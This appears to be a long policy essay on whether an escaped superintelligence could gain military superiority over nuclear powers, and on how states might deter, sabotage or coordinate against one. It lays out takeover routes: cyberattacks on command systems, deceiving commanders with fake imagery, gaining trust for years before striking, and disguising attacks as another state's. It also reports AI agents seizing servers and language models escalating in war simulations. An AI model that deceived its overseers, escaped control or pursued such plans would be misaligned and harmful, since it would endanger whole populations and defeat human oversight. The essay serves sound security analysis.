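The quickest route to military superiority is a cyberattack, which needs only computers and a network connection. OpenAI's agents took control of servers at Hugging Face within hours, and a superintelligence could presumably attack many better-defended networks at once. It might ground aircraft, disrupt supplies or take over armed drones. But in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects damage to command systems to be temporary. To permanently disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow its government. An AI with no forces of its own could do neither unless it hijacked someone else's or found human allies. If it attacked the power grid, it might also cut off its own electricity.

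Weapons research takes longer. An AI can do the thinking inside a data centre, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of work would then bring a century of progress. By the time the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first went on patrol, the science of finding it would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service. An AI might also work out military secrets without stealing them, as academic cryptographers did in the 1970s when they rediscovered methods that British intelligence had kept to itself. But to turn any discovery into a weapon, somebody has to obtain materials, build prototypes and test them.

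An AI could also influence the people who already command forces. A reader of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, compared a superintelligence to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find local allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

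This route needs no factories, and its speed depends on how quickly the AI can win trust or deceive people. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how a superintelligence could insert fake images into a satellite feed or imitate key people in a nuclear chain of command. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Persuasion experiments so far have shown nothing close to such a power. But an AI that supplies false information may not need to persuade a commander to betray anyone. Nuclear states have promised to keep a "human in the loop", but Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it.

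Control of factories and robots would give the AI the most lasting power, because it could then replace lost weapons and eventually do without people. It is also the slowest and most visible route to power. In Fearon's example, people would still have to turn a brilliant design for a drone swarm into production lines, supplies and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". An escaped AI would need to buy or seize existing plants, or persuade their owners to work for it, and most plants still depend on human workers.

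Yudkowsky has proposed a shortcut in which an AI designs biological molecules, orders them from laboratories by email and tricks someone into mixing them. The result is a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines until the AI has its own microscopic factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved the scenario's first problem, predicting how proteins fold. The later steps rely on machines that nobody has built, and the AI might need many experiments to make them work. If the shortcut is possible, most estimates of how long an AI would need are far too long.

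### What a second strike depends on

Military superiority is hardest to gain over a country with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined rivals' ability to threaten such retaliation.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have had little success coercing it on matters it cares about.

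In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the systems that carry orders to those weapons. Or it could build defences that could stop whatever the rival launches.

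Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. The submarine's owner could respond with jamming, or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon relays a simpler idea, that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could follow.

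Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the defences can be very simple, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving. A country does not need equally good AI to use them.

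The command links are the part an escaped AI could most plausibly reach, because they include computers and communications networks. A cyberattack might blind early-warning systems or delay an order to retaliate. Countries protect these links with duplicate systems, separate networks and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. They also prepare for the links to fail. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to allow retaliation after an attack on the country's leaders.

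### Eight submarines

The attacker has to find everything, so even very good sensors are inadequate. Suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all eight is 0.95^8, or 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

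| Chance of finding each submarine | All 4 found | All 8 found | All 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

To have a 99% chance of finding all eight submarines, the attacker would need a 99.87% chance of finding each. If the country also has 100 truck-mounted launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each, the chance of finding every launcher is 37%, and the chance of finding every launcher and every submarine is 24%. The attacker must then destroy them all before any can fire.

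But the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. If a new kind of sensor either finds every submarine or finds none, the attacker's chance of finding them all is 95% no matter how many there are. A single scientific breakthrough could therefore damage deterrence much more than a gradual improvement in tracking. One good countermeasure could also hide the whole fleet again.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay:

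V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds completely, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker bears either way. The attacker gains on average only if victory is worth more than V*. If I is negligible and π is 66%, victory must be worth about half the damage from retaliation. If π is 24%, it must be worth more than three times that damage. The paper contrasts this with a race to build human-level AI, where it assumes the winner dominates its rivals completely and they have no second strike. Strategists disagree about that assumption.

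### Whether AI could find and stop every weapon

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest case that an escaped superintelligence could gain military superiority. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physical impossibility, has always prevented countries from disarming a nuclear power. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90% for the country that leads in AI.

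That country could then pay for several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for missile trucks and the wakes of moving submarines. Laser satellites could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the submarines detected. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the taboo against launching one.

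Pimpale's figures support a smaller change than he predicts. At Rocket Lab and Firefly, two launch companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. He replies, in effect, that much of the production cost is also desk work. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold saving would only reduce the cost of a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the price of the missile. His example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving.

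Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the balance will continue to favour the country that wants to retaliate. A country can't rehearse a strike on all of a rival's weapons, or test malware on the rival's real command network, without risking war. A president who attacked because an AI had reportedly located all of China's nuclear weapons would risk losing many cities if the AI was wrong. Better missile defences could also lead rivals to deliver weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a state could smuggle a small bomb into a port.

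The RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim, which Fearon cites with general approval. Geist argues that even an extremely good computer may be unable to combine all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike, because the defender can keep adding decoys and withholding information. If he is right, a superintelligence could not make up for missing evidence by reasoning better. But his argument doesn't establish how many decoys a particular country needs, or whether it has them.

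The defenders' case is also weaker if AI advances very quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous periods could arise if an attacker's abilities improve faster than its rival can adapt. Something similar may have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Rivals would have some warning of a new satellite constellation, but might have none if a country suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects.

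Both sides in this dispute discuss states that use AI as a tool, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act on their own. Pimpale's projects would need launch sites, shipyards and hundreds of billions of dollars, so his argument does not easily apply to an AI in hiding. The objections about physics and testing also apply to an escaped AI, but those about politics mostly do not.

### An enemy without cities

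The threat of retaliation works on a government that wants its people and cities to survive, but an escaped AI may have no people or cities to lose. Pimpale points out that threatening to attack cities cannot deter terrorists or dictators who care about neither their own lives nor their citizens', and a rogue AI with copies in many countries might be even harder to deter. In the formula for a first strike, D could be close to zero, so the AI would gain from an attack even with a low chance of success, as long as it lost little by attacking.

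A country that wanted to retaliate would also struggle to choose a target, because some of the AI's copies might be running inside its own borders and others in countries that had nothing to do with the attack. If the AI disguised its attack as another state's, retaliation could start a war between two of the AI's victims.

For some time, however, a nuclear war would hurt the AI as well. It would need human-run power grids to operate, factories to replace its chips and networks to connect its copies. A war could destroy all three, even if nobody targeted the AI. Both I and D would then be large. This kind of restraint works without anyone making a threat, but it weakens as the AI acquires its own robots, power plants and chip factories. The most dangerous point may come when the AI can survive without human industry.

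The formula gives waiting a value of zero because a deterred state continues to exist. But an AI that expects people to find and delete it has less to lose by attacking, so a hunt that is likely to succeed might also make the AI more willing to risk an attack.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect public opinion, law and morality to restrain human leaders, as these probably helped restrain the United States when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom doubts that they would restrain a superintelligence. It might not share people's aversion to risk, and if its copies had the same aims, it wouldn't have to worry about a coup by its own followers. But like a state, it could not test its plan in advance. If failure would mean deletion, even an AI with no scruples would have good reason to be careful.

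An escaped AI that wanted to rule the world would have to overcome each nuclear power or take control of its government, whereas a state may need an advantage over only one or two rivals. If the AI ruled through human allies, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, deterrence would partly return, because nuclear powers could threaten the allies' cities.

### Intelligence, industry and time

Whether intelligence alone can bring military superiority depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, four for research and design and six for building it, testing it and training people to use it. An AI that did the research and design 100 times faster would cut the total to just over six years. Doing it infinitely fast would save only another two weeks. After that, the AI could gain much more by shortening the physical work, for example with designs that existing factories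 can make or simulations that replace some of the tests.

Christiano made a similar point about scale in Katja Grace's discussion. War requires large investments in people and equipment. If a group with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He concluded that a decisive advantage would probably require a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. Technological superiority also doesn't guarantee control over people, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power.

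These arguments are strong against the idea that an AI could design its way to victory in a few days, but weaker against an AI that uses what others have already built. Intelligence alone might be enough to paralyse some armed forces for a time or set states against each other. Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from small groups with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, which require far less industry than an army. An AI that no longer needed people could use such weapons to remove its opponents without winning a conventional war.

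Lasting control over nuclear-armed states would probably take industrial capacity and time, but the AI might be able to get both from people. The United States is already planning radar satellites and orbital interceptors like those in Pimpale's scenario, and an AI that gained control of them would not have to build its own. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that spends years gaining trust and making itself essential to infrastructure, security and major decisions, until people can no longer resist it.

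Waiting is risky for the AI, since each year people have another chance to discover it and other developers have more time to build a more capable one. It would be a good strategy only for an AI that could stay hidden or keep people's trust, and also keep up with newer AIs. The more of their weapons, factories and decisions people hand over to AI in the meantime, the less such an AI would have to build or conquer for itself.

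## How states would respond to a captive or escaped superintelligence

A superintelligence that is completely sealed off adds nothing to its owner's military power. A government gains from it only by asking it for something and acting on the answer, and each use gives the AI another way to affect the world. The government has an army, but is otherwise in the position of Alice, who builds whatever Yudkowsky and Soares's confined AI tells her to build.

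Military uses differ in how much the AI has to send or control, and in how well people can check it first.

| Military use | What the AI sends or controls | What people can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rival's code | A short key | Nearly everything, by trying the key |
| Finding flaws in a rival's software | A description of each flaw | Most of it, by reproducing the flaw |
| Designing weapons | Blueprints that factories follow | Whatever tests of a prototype reveal |
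| Advising on strategy | Plans and arguments that commanders read | Little, because the outcome depends on how a rival reacts |
| Running cyberattacks or commanding drones | Networks or weapons, directly | Almost nothing, because the AI acts too fast |

Narrow uses of a contained AI can be very valuable, as codebreaking was in the Second World War. But a decisive strategic advantage would probably require new weapons, attacks on networks and fast control of military forces, so a government that wanted one would have to remove many of the restrictions that contain the AI.

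A government that keeps a superintelligent AI contained also has trouble proving it. From outside, a data centre whose AI answers one yes-or-no question a week looks much like one whose AI is designing missiles, so a rival may prepare for the worse case.

### A rival close behind

A rival's progress makes it riskier for a government to delay using its captive AI. Suppose military use today would carry a 40% risk of escape, and each month of further testing cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. Suppose also that the government considers being overtaken by a rival as bad as an escape. If the rival has a 1% chance of overtaking it each month, the government does best to wait about 14 months, when the risk of escape will have fallen to 9%. If that monthly chance is 5%, it does best to wait only two months and accept a 32% risk of escape.

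These figures are invented, and a government that thought an escape much worse than defeat would wait longer. But the rival faces the same choice, so each side's hurry gives the other a reason to hurry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. RAND found that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task, could take this form. But winning is worth less to a government that expects to lose control of the AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

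### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that is losing the race to build superintelligence could try to stop its rival from succeeding. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect powerful countries to sabotage any foreign AI project that seems an imminent threat to their survival, and they want governments to use the threat of sabotage to create a stable system of deterrence.

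Countries would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than attack its cities, and they would carry out the threat before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

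Fear of an escape is as much a motive for sabotage as fear of a rival's success. A rival that keeps control of a superintelligence may use it to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the escaped AI threatens everyone. Even a sincere promise to use the AI peacefully doesn't remove the motive for sabotage, because the government making it could still lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would have good reason for alarm if a country let AIs design their own successors with little human oversight. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and propose treating it as a red line.

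A government would start with mild measures and escalate if its rival carried on. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes an escalation ladder that begins with cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, perhaps by hired criminals who cut cables. The next steps are frequent assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centres and power supplies, and tactical nuclear strikes. The final step is an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions.

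The lower rungs are also supposed to warn the rival that it is close to a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a country that would never learn who was responsible. That is reasonable for deterrence, but a rival that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not know it has been warned.

MAIM also conflicts with containment, because it works only if AI projects remain open to attack. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. The AI might escape through the same flaws that saboteurs use to get in. A cyberattack that disabled a data centre's monitoring could also free a superintelligence already held there, so sabotage is much safer before a project has a dangerous AI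 to release.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Critics doubt that a government would know when to strike. Delaney notes that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's inventors admit. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the approach assumes that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent a superintelligence. If recursion took only days or weeks, as one critic fears, a rival might see the red line crossed but have too little time to act.

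Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, a decisive step towards superintelligence could look like ordinary research, which would make it harder to notice than a cyberattack that blacked out a country.

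Fear of sabotage could also lead a government to hide its AI project, either by moving it to hardened underground sites or by spreading training over many smaller ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would be so slow and expensive that the country would fall behind, and that rivals would read it as a sign of hostile intent. Dispersal would also make containment harder, because operators would have to guard copies of the weights in more places.

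The most serious objection is that threatening to destroy a rival's AI project could lead to war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and can easily misread it. They also doubt the threat would work, because a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

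Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race, and that agreed escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce them. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even without a named policy of doing so. But inspections need trust that repeated sabotage would destroy, so their case is strongest if governments adopt the talks and inspections before any attack.

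Delaney's forecast assumes that the United States is in the lead and has three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in these estimates, since raising each by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each gives 15%. There is also a substantial chance of conflict, because China might attack and the United States might not back down. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because their AI programmes are probably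 only months apart.

### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making countries less vulnerable instead of making their AI projects easier to destroy. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike made striking first pointless. They want the United States to protect its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, so they don't propose trying to win the AI race or limiting its speed.

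Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds mutual promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would take time to produce benefits, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. On this view, governments should worry less about a sudden transfer of power than about a growing series of separate dangers, including terrorism and AIs that escape.

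The uneven abilities of current models fit Mazarr's argument, but rapid progress could still prove him wrong, as Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion implies. Mazarr accepts that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. His essay reports that neither American nor Chinese leaders seemed to expect a sudden, decisive leap, and his strategy would be much harder to sustain if they came to expect one.

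Dispersing AI projects to protect them from attack would give operators more places to guard. But resilience has a major advantage over sabotage because backup power stations and secure communications help even against an unidentified attacker.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise shows how much a response can depend on identifying the attacker. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

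The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

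The players' preferred response to the first attack depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

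The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so players wanted to identify the attacker before choosing between the two. They found some steps that would help in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres, protecting military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they were unsure whether the government could selectively shut down machines, since private companies, some foreign, build and run most of them.

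By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted backups for essential services, communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a way to counterattack. Their suggestions for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, players also discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

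An exercise like this reveals missing plans better than it predicts what governments would do. The players had two hours and no real intelligence agencies to consult, and nobody played the Chinese government. The scenario also settled attribution after a week, but a superintelligence that covered its tracks might prevent attribution altogether.

### An escape that looks like an attack

Suppose an AI escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into Chinese power companies and data centres in search of computing power. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and find that an American model is carrying it out. The laboratory has noticed nothing, so American officials truthfully deny any involvement, but their denial is weak evidence because a guilty government would also deny it.

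The investigators would have trouble telling a runaway AI from a government attack. Suppose they start out 90% confident that a government is behind any attack on this scale. The American servers and model are weak evidence either way, because both explanations predict them. The investigators then notice that the intruder hardly tried to hide, which they judge five times as likely from a runaway AI as from a spy agency. The odds of a runaway AI rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises its probability from 10% to 36%. A government attack is still the more likely explanation despite good evidence of an escape, and a superintelligence could plant evidence to make it seem even more likely.

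China might now sabotage American AI data centres, as everyone would expect under MAIM. This would not stop copies of the AI already running elsewhere, and it could destroy the records people need to recognise and find them. The United States, having attacked no one, would see the sabotage as an unprovoked strike on its territory. If American engineers had meanwhile begun disconnecting networks to contain the escape, Chinese commanders might mistake that for preparation for war.

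Delay would help the AI throughout. If its copies doubled every three days, states that spent a week suspecting each other would have about five times as many to find. A week is a reasonable guess, since Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, even though nobody involved was preparing for war.

Governments might also consult AI about how to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Later studies found similar behaviour in newer models. In a real crisis, advice to escalate would add to the pressure on leaders to act before they knew who had attacked them.

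The simplest remedy is for the country that lost the AI to say so immediately. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it has a reason to keep quiet. If losing control of an AI justifies sabotage, a government that admits an escape may invite attacks on its remaining AI projects. Rivals would have to agree beforehand to help a country that promptly reports an escape.

### A line to Beijing

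Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The two governments have since agreed to create something similar. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out the disputed question of chip exports. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their summit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments announcing a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement describes a dialogue on "super intelligence", but the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the channel is not reserved for anything as capable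 as Bostrom's superintelligence.

In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen later that month. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no commitment to slow AI development, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements as of November 17 did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

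A government can't report an escape it hasn't heard about, and OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice its own in July. California's 15-day reporting deadline is also far too long for a hotline. The hotline must also run on equipment that an escaped AI could not reach, or the AI could block or forge warnings.

The receiving government needs a reason to believe the message, because a country that had attacked on purpose could use the hotline to blame a runaway AI. The sender could offer evidence, such as records of the escape and the passwords the AI had stolen. It could also send a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model's weights, which would let the other side recognise an exact copy without receiving the model. The hash would no longer match if the AI changed even one weight, so it would be useful only at first.

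In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and start a war. A similar promise about AI would define when to send an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular tests of the line would help build that habit and show each side how long the other takes to answer.

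A warning is of limited use without a plan for responding to it. The players in RAND's exercise wanted lists of systems to disconnect and arrangements with the companies that run them. A plan shared between countries would also need a way for each side to tell that the other's disconnections are defensive. The terms that the United States and China announced cover alerts and discussion, but not a joint shutdown. Agreeing on a joint shutdown would be much harder than setting up a telephone line, because each government would have to reveal some of its weak points to the other.

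### What inspectors could measure

Formal arms control for military AI is further away. Fujimoto and Benz argue that such treaties need reliable verification, and that nobody has a good enough method for AI. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show that a model is safe or what an army will use it for.

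AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that make negotiation hard. Private companies lead its development, its essential parts are digital, and it may change substantially while diplomats negotiate a treaty. The climate for arms control is also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding limits and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, through which countries share information about their military AI without committing to cuts.

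Governments could already verify some things if they agreed to. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These could reveal a large secret project, but an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns very little about how well its operators have contained the AI inside.
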